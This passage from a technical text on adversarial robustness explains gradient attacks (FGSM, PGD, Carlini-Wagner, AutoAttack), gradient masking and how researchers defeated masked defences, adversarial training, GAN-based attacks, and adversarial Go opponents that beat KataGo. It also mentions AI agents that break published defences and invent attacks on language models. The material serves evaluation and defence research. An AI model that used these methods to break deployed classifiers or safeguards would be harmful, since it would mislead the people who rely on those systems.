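Random testing can estimate average error, but it is a poor way to find the worst case. In the earlier example of a linear score over 784 pixels, a change of 0.01 per pixel in the worst direction shifted the score by 3.92, while random changes of the same size typically shifted it by 0.14 (one standard deviation). Suppose this score is a margin and equals 1 for some image. An error then requires a shift of 1, or about seven standard deviations, which fewer than one random change in a hundred billion achieves. A million random changes would almost certainly produce no errors, but a single change of 0.0026 per pixel in the worst direction would produce one.

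In a linear model, the signs of the weights give the worst direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes an attack that uses this direction on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a neural network, the worst direction depends on the input, so the search has to compute the gradient at each point it visits. This takes little computation, because one forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for all the pixels at once.

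### One step or many

The same paper introduced the simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It works as follows:

1. Compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, keeping the weights fixed.
3. Move every input value by ε in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Run the model on the result and check its answer.

The formula is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)), where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and sign replaces each number with 1, −1 or 0.

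In the example network at (1, 0.5), the margin has the gradient (0, 2). The loss falls as the margin rises, so the loss gradient points the opposite way and has signs (0, −1). With ε = 0.55, the attack leaves x1 unchanged and lowers x2 to −0.05. At (1, −0.05), the two units output 0.95 and 1.05, so the margin is −0.1. This input is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it.

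FGSM can miss counterexamples because it relies on the gradient at the starting point. In the same network at (0.5, 0.7), with ε = 0.8, the rival's unit is inactive, the margin is 1.2, and the margin's gradient is (1, 1). FGSM therefore lowers both inputs and arrives at (−0.3, −0.1), where both units give zero and the margin is exactly 0, which is a tie rather than an error. Raising x1 and lowering x2 would have reached an error at (1.3, −0.1), which is also in the perturbation set and has a margin of 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2.

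Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Take a step of size α, smaller than ε, in the direction given by the signs of the gradient.
3. Project the result back into the set. With an L-infinity limit, this means resetting any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value.
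4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.
5. Start again from other random points, and keep the most harmful result.

The formula for one step is x(t+1) = Π(x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t)))), where Π stands for the projection.

In the example, PGD needs random starts because, even with small steps, it would drift from (0.5, 0.7) towards the same tie. Any start with x1 greater than x2 leads to an error, and such points make up 38% of the perturbation set. The probability that ten random starts all miss is therefore less than 1%.

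In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) examined how much the starting point matters in real networks by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The searches ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that rare points with much higher loss could still exist.

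*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes one explanation for FGSM's success, that networks behave almost linearly near an input. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces joined at bends, and the paper gives a way to compute exactly where a straight line through the input space crosses those bends. Images and their FGSM versions lay on different pieces, and there were more bends in the FGSM direction than in random ones. These findings count against the linear explanation as originally stated, but they don't refute its argument that many small effects add up, since a function can bend often and still fall steadily. The bends are also a reason to recompute the gradient as the input changes.

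### The Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack

FGSM and PGD look for the most harmful change within a fixed ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presents an attack that looks instead for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The attack minimises a weighted sum of the size of the change and a measure of how far the network is from giving that label, and adjusts the weighting to make the change as small as possible. At (1, 0.5) in the example network, the smallest change is just over 0.5 in x2. On one ImageNet network, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of 1/255, could be enough to produce the chosen label.

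Carlini and Wagner also compared different losses and found that the choice could greatly affect an attack's success. The loss now named after them is the highest rival score minus the correct score, or the negative of the margin. Unlike the usual loss, it does not level off when the network is very confident.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, addressed a practical problem, which was that the result of PGD depended on settings each tester chose. Their package, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

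- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using the usual loss
- the same method with a loss based on ratios of score differences, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest harmful change
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random modifications, guided by the model's scores.

The self-adjusting version starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then continues from the best point found so far.

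Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original papers reported, and for 13 models it was more than ten percentage points lower. The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across the models with an L-infinity limit, the best fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with the usual loss and 50.4% with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Adjusting the step size automatically lowered each figure by only about one point.

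### Masked gradients

A gradient search may find nothing because the model is robust, or because the gradient is useless. Suppose the example network first rounds each input to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to x2 then has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM stays at (1, 0.5) and finds no counterexample at any ε. PGD cannot move from its random starts, so it succeeds only if one of them is already a counterexample. With ε = 0.6, the perturbation set contains (1, −0.1), where the margin is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, but only about 4% of random starts are counterexamples. Rounding does make the network slightly more robust, because x2 now has to fall below about −0.05 instead of 0 before the answer changes, which increases the smallest harmful change from 0.5 to 0.55. But a tester who used FGSM, or PGD with only a few starts, would probably conclude that no harmful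 change exists.

This problem is called gradient masking, and it can arise even if the network itself doesn't round anything. Multiplying both scores in the example network by 100 leaves every answer the same but raises the margin at (1, 0.5) to 100, so the probability of the correct label differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁴³. At ordinary precision, a computer rounds that probability to exactly 1, and the gradient of the usual loss becomes zero. The Carlini-Wagner loss still has a usable gradient. The ratio loss in AutoAttack doesn't change, because it divides one score difference by another, which cancels the factor of 100.

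Large scores explain the apparent success of defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. The method had reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scaled the scores back down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of digit images. The new attacks in the longer paper succeeded on every image.

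Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year, whose designers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially, while keeping to the limits that each defence's designers had set.

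They found three causes and a workaround for each. When a step such as rounding has no useful gradient, the attacker runs the model normally but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced that step. For the rounded example network, the attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. This restores the gradient (0, 2), and one step with ε = 0.6 reaches (1, −0.1). When the model makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many of them. When the defence's computation is so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes, the attacker replaces that computation with a simpler one or rewrites the problem to avoid it. The table gives one defence of each type, tested with ε = 0.031 (about 8/255).

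| Defence | Why the gradient misled | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros | Abrupt steps | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding of the image | Random choices | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | Very long computation | 46% | 9% |

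The designers of thermometer encoding also combined it with adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. The designers' own results had already given reason to doubt the 80% figure, because adversarial examples made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%. This meant that an attacker without access to the model had done better than one with full access.

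### A checklist for attack-based evaluations

These failures suggest what to check before accepting a claim that a model withstood an attack. Items 3 to 5 cover the five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed.

1. The evaluation states the perturbation set, the value of ε and what the attacker knows. Secrecy about the model's design is a weak basis for a claim, and so is a limit on the attacker's computing time.
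2. The attack covers the whole system, including any rounding, compression or random step, and the tester adapted it after the defence was final. If the designers then change the defence, someone has to adapt the attack again.
3. Attacks with many steps succeed at least as often as one-step attacks. If they don't, the search is probably getting stuck.
4. Attacks that use gradients find everything that simpler ones find. Random sampling, even of 100,000 points, or examples borrowed from another model should not reveal errors that the gradient search missed.
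5. The success rate rises with ε and eventually reaches 100%. Since an ε of 0.5 allows every image to become the same grey, no classifier can then be right more than 10% of the time on ten equally common classes. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an earlier paper, which had tested only with FGSM, reported 70% accuracy at an ε of 0.7.
6. Further steps and restarts no longer change the result. On one of Mądry and colleagues' digit networks, accuracy was 93.2% after a single run of 40 steps but 89.3% after 20 runs of 100 steps.
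7. An input counts as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Suppose two attacks each break 30% of the images, but not the same ones. Reporting the stronger attack gives an accuracy of 70%, when the true figure is at most 40%.
8. For a model that makes random choices, the attack averages gradients over several runs, and the tester repeats the final check.

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises an influential 2019 checklist that calls for adaptive attacks, a variety of attacks and a check that the attacks have converged. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the checklist could overestimate robustness, so they wanted a test with no settings to choose.

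A model can also pass every check and still have masked gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the absence of the five warning signs as proof that gradients were sound, especially for defences that add random noise. Athalye and colleagues had themselves cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. The automated tool in *Auto-ART* (2026) detected masking in 11 of 12 set-ups known to have it, but with so few cases the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 64%.

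A counterexample therefore shows that the model is brittle, provided that the change to the input does not alter the right answer. An unsuccessful search shows only that these attacks failed, and ruling out counterexamples altogether requires a mathematical proof.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the attack to improve the model. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

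min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for a change to the input and S for the set of allowed changes. The inner maximization searches for the most harmful allowed change to each training example, and the outer minimization searches for weights that keep the resulting loss low. If the true maximum loss were low enough for every training example, no allowed change could cause an error on any of them.

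In a linear model, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst change lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3.92 in the 784-pixel example. Training can therefore improve matters by raising the margin on unchanged images or by shrinking weights that contribute little. For a neural network, nobody can compute the maximum so easily, and PGD provides an approximation. Each round of training has three steps:

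1. Run PGD on a small batch of training images.
2. Keep the original labels, because the changes should not affect the right answer.
3. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

Training with seven PGD steps takes roughly eight times as much computation per update as ordinary training. Methods that need less computation are less reliable. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that training with FGSM reduced a digit network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, which again shows that random changes reveal little about the worst case. But Mądry and colleagues found that when ε was large, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle those examples and had no robustness to PGD.

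On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, a network trained to resist such attacks correctly classified 87.3% of unchanged images and 45.8% of images altered by 20 steps of PGD. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on unchanged images. The robust network scored 56.1% against FGSM, a weaker attack, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten points.

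Adversarial training has other pitfalls. Small networks sometimes assigned every image to one class. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then falls significantly, so a developer who saves only the final version may lose much of the benefit. The protection also depends on the perturbation set used in training. Mądry and colleagues' digit network, trained with ε = 0.3, lost accuracy sharply soon after ε exceeded that value, and Athalye and colleagues noted that training with an L-infinity bound gives only limited protection when perturbations are measured in other ways.

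### Current scores on RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to compare robust models. Its operators also invite attacks designed for particular models, in case new defences become adapted to AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results for 186 RobustBench models. Nearly all were at least slightly less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The table shows the most robust model in each category. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after AutoAttack.

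| Test set and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has risen by about 30 points since Mądry and colleagues' network, but models still misclassify nearly a quarter of the test images under changes that are hard to see. The newest model in Bunzel's collection dates from 2024, so progress seems to have slowed or moved elsewhere.

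The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models often have different and stronger designs. Among networks of the same design, the robust ones are on average 4 to 14 points less accurate on clean inputs, depending on the category. These figures are also approximate, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections, which may have used different training recipes. Someone choosing a model has to decide whether an attack is likely enough to justify more errors on ordinary inputs.

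### Larger models and attacks designed by AI

Larger models resist some changes better. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the rate at which changes fooled image models fell by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. This is an average over changes such as random perturbations, masks and image corruptions. None of these changes were optimised against the particular model using its gradients, so the result is weak evidence about worst-case error.

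*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studies spam classifiers built from language models of different sizes. The experimenters trained each one adversarially until a strong gradient-guided attack on the text succeeded less than 10% of the time. The computation this required grew as the model's size raised to a power between 0.55 and 0.66, so a model ten times as large needed about 3.5 to 4.6 times as much computation for its defence, while its original training took ten times as much. Larger models therefore needed more computation to defend, but less relative to their original training. When the experimenters trained with a weaker attack that picked words or word fragments at random, no model reached the target.

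AI has changed the attacker's side more clearly. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the papers and code of published image defences and asked for adversarial examples that defeated those defences. Together, the agents broke 87% of defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 37% of those in their original research code. The best single model named in the paper, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the defences in original code, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. These figures are for models from 2025 and probably understate what current ones can do.

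The benchmark has two weaknesses as a measure of the defences themselves. Some of the code simplified the original defence or used poor settings, so breaking it does not always refute the paper's claims. Carlini and colleagues could also run the defences from only 46 of the 211 papers with suitable code, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. An assessor checking an old robustness claim may therefore be unable to run the model.

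By March 2026, agents could also invent attack methods. The agents in *Claudini* (2026) designed algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones against language models, and the paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defence. Automated search would make item 2 of the checklist much easier to satisfy, because adapting an attack to each new defence has until now taken expert time. A robust accuracy measured with a fixed set of attacks from 2020 may also fall when someone uses a current agent to attack the same model.

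## Training a second network to find failures

Gradient attacks run a new search for each input and usually stay close to an existing image. A second network can avoid both limits. Once trained, it can alter a thousand images in a fraction of a second, generate entirely new ones, or play against the model in a game.

Researchers use the term "adversarial network" in two senses. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), two networks compete during training so that one learns to produce realistic data, and there need not be a model under test. In robustness testing, an adversarial network is a network trained to make a fixed target model fail. Some methods fit both descriptions.

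### How a GAN works

A GAN has a generator G, which turns a short list of random numbers z into an image, and a discriminator D, which outputs the probability that an image is real. The random numbers are the latent variables. Training alternates between improving D at telling real images from generated ones and adjusting G so that D rates its images as more likely to be real. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems*, give the original objective, which in words is

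min over G of max over D of [ average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z ].

If D gives every real image a probability of 0.9 and every generated image 0.1, the value is ln 0.9 + ln 0.9 = −0.21. If D can't tell them apart and always outputs 0.5, the value is 2 × ln 0.5 = −1.39. Training D raises the value, and training G lowers it.

This training is unstable. One common result is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of image in the data. A generator of handwritten digits might never draw a 7 with a crossbar, for example. A classifier that fails only on crossed 7s would pass every test built with that generator.

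### AdvGAN: fool the target, look real, stay small

AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced, uses a GAN to make small changes to existing images. Its generator takes an image x instead of random numbers and outputs a perturbation G(x). The target network, whose weights stay fixed, then classifies x + G(x). The full loss is

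L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge,

where α and β set the relative weight of the terms.

- L_adv rewards fooling the target. It is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of a chosen wrong label, and it stops at zero once the target gives the wrong label.
- L_GAN rewards looking real. It is the GAN objective with x + G(x) in place of G(z). The discriminator compares the altered images with real ones from the original class, which discourages the generator from turning a 3 into a convincing 8.
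- L_hinge rewards staying small. It is max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − c), where ‖G(x)‖ is the L2 norm of the perturbation and c is a limit that the tester chooses.

The last term is only a soft limit. If c is 0.55 in the example network, lowering x2 by 0.55 at (1, 0.5) causes an error without any penalty. At (1, 0.7), x2 has to fall by more than 0.7, which exceeds the limit by more than 0.15. If β is small, training may still produce perturbations over the limit, so a tester has to measure every perturbation afterwards. Xiao and colleagues compared attacks under a separate L-infinity limit, which was 0.3 for MNIST.

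They also tested what each term in the loss contributes. On MNIST, a generator trained with the full loss fooled the target 98.3% of the time. Removing the discriminator lowered the rate to 91.1%, and also replacing the hinge with a plain size penalty lowered it to 86.2%. The discriminator's benefit is surprising, since requiring realism restricts the generator. It may have made training more stable.

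The main advantage is speed. AdvGAN produced 1,000 altered images in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for attacks that optimise each image separately. These times exclude training the generator.

AdvGAN can also attack a model whose weights are secret. The tester trains a copy on the model's outputs and then trains the generator against the copy. When Xiao and colleagues trained the copy once, on ordinary images, the attack's success rate ranged from 10.3% to 87.3% across five networks. A copy that matches the model on ordinary images may not match it on the altered images used in the attack. When they kept updating the copy with the model's outputs on the generator's newest images, the range rose to between 78.5% and 94.0%.

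AdvGAN had modest results against a well-defended network. In a public challenge that Mądry and colleagues ran, their robust digit network still classified 88.93% of AdvGAN's images correctly, close to the result of repeated PGD on one of their digit networks. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) objects that AdvGAN's other tests included only defences trained on FGSM examples, though the review also lists PGD training among the defences tested.

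A generator has to learn one rule for all inputs, whereas PGD works on each input separately. The generator's failure to change an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is robust. Running PGD on the same input is a sensible second check.

AdvGAN also needs a separate generator for each wrong label, so a classifier with 1,000 labels would need 1,000 generators. Bai and colleagues' AI-GAN takes the wrong label as a second input, so one generator can handle all the labels. They report success rates of about 90% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They preferred to target a specific wrong label because an attack that accepts any error may only make the classifier mistake a German shepherd for a Doberman.

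### Searching the latent variables for realistic failures

A forger who wants to confuse a self-driving car does not have to put stickers on an existing stop sign. The forger can make a new one, with a different size or font, that people still recognise. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used this example to argue for testing with entirely new images. They searched for images that people can recognise but the target gets wrong, using a GAN that takes a label as well as latent variables. The steps are:

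1. Choose an intended label, such as 3, and draw random latent variables z⁰.
2. Generate an image and run the target on it.
3. Adjust the latent variables with gradients, keeping both networks fixed, to reduce the loss below.
4. When the target makes an error, ask people what the image shows.

The loss for a chosen wrong label is

L = −log f(wrong label) + λ1 · average of max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ2 · log c(intended label).

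Here f is the probability that the target assigns to a label, and c is the probability that a second classifier assigns to it. The first term rewards fooling the target. The second term keeps each latent variable within about ε of its starting value, so ε limits latent variables here, not pixels. Without this term, searches from different starting points might all end at the same image. The third term favours images that the second classifier still classifies as a 3.

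Small changes to a few pixels rarely alter what an image shows, but a newly generated image has only the label the generator was asked for, which may be wrong. Song and colleagues therefore asked five paid workers to label each image, with the option of answering that it showed none of the classes, and took the majority answer. On ordinary MNIST digits, the workers' majority answers matched the recorded labels 99.6% of the time, so careless labelling can explain few of the results.

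The targets included two networks with certified defences, which come with a proof that no change up to a given size alters the answer on particular images. The others had undergone adversarial training. In the table, the middle column gives the share of images on which an attack with small changes succeeds or, for the certified networks, the upper limit that the proof guarantees. The last column gives the share of the new images that people assigned to the intended class.

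| Target | Small changes | New images confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| First certified digit network, ε = 0.1 | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Second certified digit network, ε = 0.1 | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues' digit network | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House-number network | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Network classifying faces by gender | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The proofs still hold because they cover only images close to the originals. The two columns also measure different things. Every image in the last column had already fooled the target, so the figure shows how often a reported failure was genuine. It doesn't measure how common such failures are among realistic images.

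Agreement was lower than average for images meant to show a 1. People agreed that these images showed a 1 in only 48.3% of cases for the first certified network and 57.3% for the second, so about half of the supposed errors on this digit were faults of the generator. When Song and colleagues paired their images with real ones, people picked out the synthetic image 77% to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the images were only partly realistic.

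Most of the confirmed images did not fool other networks. An ordinarily trained version of Mądry and colleagues' network classified 95.1% of the confirmed images correctly, compared with 99.5% of ordinary test images. This suggests that the images were readable and that the failures were largely specific to the network under attack.

*AT-GAN* (2019) points out that an image can satisfy the second classifier without looking realistic, so replacing the people with that classifier would be cheaper but less reliable. Better generators make the human check easier to pass. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), which used the later generator StyleGAN, the majority of three workers gave the correct label to 99.2% of 4,800 altered images of scenes and objects. The figure was 98.7% for changes to image style, which were coarser and left a few images unrecognisable.

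Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps, can replace the GAN in this search. They tend to cover the variety in their training data better than GANs do, which reduces the risk from mode collapse. But the gradient has to pass through every step, so each search takes more computation, and the gradient may shrink or explode as it did with PixelDefend. People still have to check the labels.

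### Tuning the generator to one classifier

Song and colleagues left the generator unchanged and ran a new search over its latent variables for every image. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019), Dunn, Pouget and colleagues trained the generator itself to produce images that the target gets wrong, which made each image 400 to 2,000 times faster to produce.

Making images realistic conflicts with making them fool the target. Dunn and colleagues compared the gradients for the two goals and found that they came to point in nearly opposite directions when the GAN was trained from scratch. They first trained the GAN on realism alone, which reduced the conflict. They then used a combined loss that gives little further reward once the target is wrong, and applied it only at a random share of the training steps, training for realism at the others. Raising that share produces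 more failures but less realistic images.

Dunn and colleagues used a GAN with extra training to find failures in a digit classifier that was proven robust to small changes. People confirmed the intended label for 80% of the images that the classifier got wrong. Without the extra training, the GAN produced far fewer such images, and people confirmed the label for only 66% of them. Someone who counted every disagreement with the intended label as a classifier error would therefore have blamed the classifier for many of the generator's mistakes.

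Workers tested the generated images' realism by trying to pick the one generated image out of ten. They picked the wrong image about 50% of the time, compared with the 90% expected if the generated images were perfectly realistic.

Adversarial training did not stop this attack. In each round, the researchers tuned a fresh copy of the original GAN against the classifier, added 80,000 of its images to the training data, and trained the classifier until it got almost all of them right. Even after 30 rounds, a newly tuned copy could fool the classifier more than 80% of the time.

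Dunn and colleagues also tuned BigGAN, a large image generator, against an ImageNet classifier. After 40 training steps, the classifier got more than 99% of the images wrong. But in these experiments the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality, typically fell from 70 to 12. The human check covered only digits. People may not have been able to classify some of the misclassified images either, so the 99% figure is weak evidence that the classifier is brittle.

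### Robustness to pixel changes and to latent changes

Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, tested whether networks that resist small pixel changes also resist realistic ones by measuring both kinds of robustness for the same classifiers. To measure robustness in latent space, they found latent variables l that reproduce a real image, then used PGD to look for the smallest change to l that alters the classifier's answer.

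Large latent values can make a generator produce odd images, so they based the search on a form of noise that keeps the values typical:

l′ = (l + s · δ) / √(1 + s²).

Here δ is random noise and s is its strength. Adding noise increases the spread of the values, and the division restores the original spread. With s = 0.5, the division shrinks l by 10.6%, and the search for a harmful change starts around the shrunken values.

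The researchers trained five classifiers on each of three tasks, which were reading digits, classifying faces by gender, and telling bedrooms from churches. Two of the five learned from images with visible noise, which made them more robust to pixel changes. On digits, the classifiers that were more robust to pixel changes were also more robust to latent changes. On faces and buildings, the two kinds of robustness showed no positive association, and some comparisons gave a negative one. On faces, for example, the smallest pixel change that fooled the noise-trained classifier was 3.5 times as large as for the ordinary one (0.0143 compared with 0.0041), but the smallest latent changes that fooled them were almost the same (0.0957 and 0.0972).

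Accuracy on unaltered images predicted a classifier's robustness in latent space better than pixel robustness did. However, the latent changes that fooled pixel-robust classifiers caused larger pixel changes than those that fooled the other classifiers.

The result is a good reason to test both kinds of robustness, but it does not show that they are unrelated in general. The comparison covers only five small classifiers per task. With s = 0.5, about half of the smallest harmful changes to faces also produced visible flaws in the image, so some of the errors may come from the generator's weaknesses. Because PGD may miss smaller harmful changes, the latent figures probably overstate robustness, perhaps by different amounts for different classifiers.

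### Learning which changes to allow

A latent search may change anything that the generator can vary, including things that matter. An assessor who wants to test one kind of change, such as lighting, needs a generator that varies only that. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, trained such generators on pairs of images, for instance the same room under two different lights. During training, an encoder network compresses what distinguishes the two images into latent variables z, and the generator g rebuilds the second image from the first image and z. The learned perturbation set for an image x is then

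S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε },

which means every image that the generator can make from x with latent variables of limited size.

They proposed two checks that an assessor can run on pairs held out from training. The first tests whether the set contains something close to each real changed image, using the smallest difference that a search over z can find. The second tests whether real changes are likely under the generator, using the average difference when z is random. For common image corruptions on CIFAR-10, the smallest difference was 0.005 and the average was 0.029. For lighting, the values were 0.006 and 0.049. If these are mean squared errors on pixels from 0 to 1, a value of 0.005 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.07 per pixel. That is more than twice 8/255, so the generator can miss fine detail that a classifier may depend on.

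Neither check detects images that should not be in the set. A generator might reproduce every real change in lighting but also, for some unusual z, erase a chair. A search for the worst case may well find that z and count the model's failure to recognise the missing chair as an error. The assessor therefore has to inspect the most harmful images as well as random ones.

*GREAT Score* (2023) uses a ready-made generator to estimate a classifier's overall robustness without attacking it. It needs only the classifier's predictions on generated images, so it could also evaluate online face-recognition services without access to their weights. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it ranked models much as RobustBench does. Its theory covers only L2 changes. The score also relies on the generated images resembling real ones, so agreement with RobustBench on standard photographs does not show that it would be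 accurate for, say, medical scans.

### Proofs that cover a whole set of generated images

Testers can join a generator to the network they want to check and treat the pair as one network whose inputs are the latent variables. Suppose a generator for the example network turns one latent variable z into the point (1, 0.5 + 0.3z). The margin is then 1 + 0.6z, which lies between 0.4 and 1.6 for every z between −1 and 1. This one calculation proves that the network is right on all of the infinitely many points the generator can produce from those values of z.

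The same idea makes proofs about images more manageable. If a generator produces road images from the distance to the car ahead and a few latent variables, a range for each of these inputs defines a set of images. A verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification, can then work with those few inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

Three benchmarks described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, have this structure.

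| Benchmark | Joined networks | Inputs that vary | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | A generator of road images and its discriminator | Distance to the vehicle ahead and four latent variables | The discriminator's estimate of the distance stays close to the requested distance |
| Real-world distribution shifts | A generator of slanted digits and a digit classifier | Latent variables that control the slant of one fixed image | The classifier gives the correct digit |
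| LinearizeNN | A generator of taxiway images and an aircraft controller | Sideways position, heading error and two latent variables | The controller's output stays close to that of a simple linear formula |

The digit benchmark has 792 inputs, of which 784 are the fixed pixels of the original image and the other eight are for the slant.

Each proof covers less than its subject suggests. The first benchmark uses the discriminator to check the generator's images, but the two networks were trained together. If the generator produced an image of a vehicle at 12 metres when the input was 10, and the discriminator had learned to classify that image as 10, the pair would pass. In the taxiing benchmark, two latent variables represent everything that can change in the surroundings. A proof would show that the controller behaves like the linear formula on the generated images, but engineers would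 have to show separately that the formula keeps the aircraft on the taxiway.

The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. In the example network, a generator that produces (1 + z, 0.5) varies only x1. The margin is never negative at these points, so a proof would succeed for every z, even though the network fails at (1, −0.1). Similarly, a proof about taxiing that relies on a generator trained without images of snow does not cover snow.

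### Adversarial players and the Go program KataGo

For a program that plays a game, the second network can be an opponent, which can affect the program's inputs only by making legal moves. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such opponents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in visits. At 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

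The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights or compute gradients through it. They trained the adversary, as they called the opponent, as follows:

1. Start with random weights, so that the adversary explores unusual play instead of copying KataGo.
2. Play against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learn only from the adversary's own moves.
3. When searching ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent would play as it does.
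4. Begin with early, weak versions of KataGo, and move to later versions and more search as the adversary improves.

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Human players would normally agree to remove the adversary's stranded stones before counting, so this failure depended partly on the scoring rules. The researchers fixed it by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result.

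They then repeated the attack and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary led KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, and KataGo did not respond until the adversary could capture the whole ring. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7% at 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched version, it still won 72% at ten million visits. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

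Even amateurs could beat the adversaries at Go, so the adversaries did not beat KataGo by being stronger players. Human experts also learned to use the ring attack against KataGo and several other top programs. KataGo closely fits the definition of brittleness because it plays far better than any person in ordinary games but loses in positions that people find easy to handle.

### Attempts to fix KataGo

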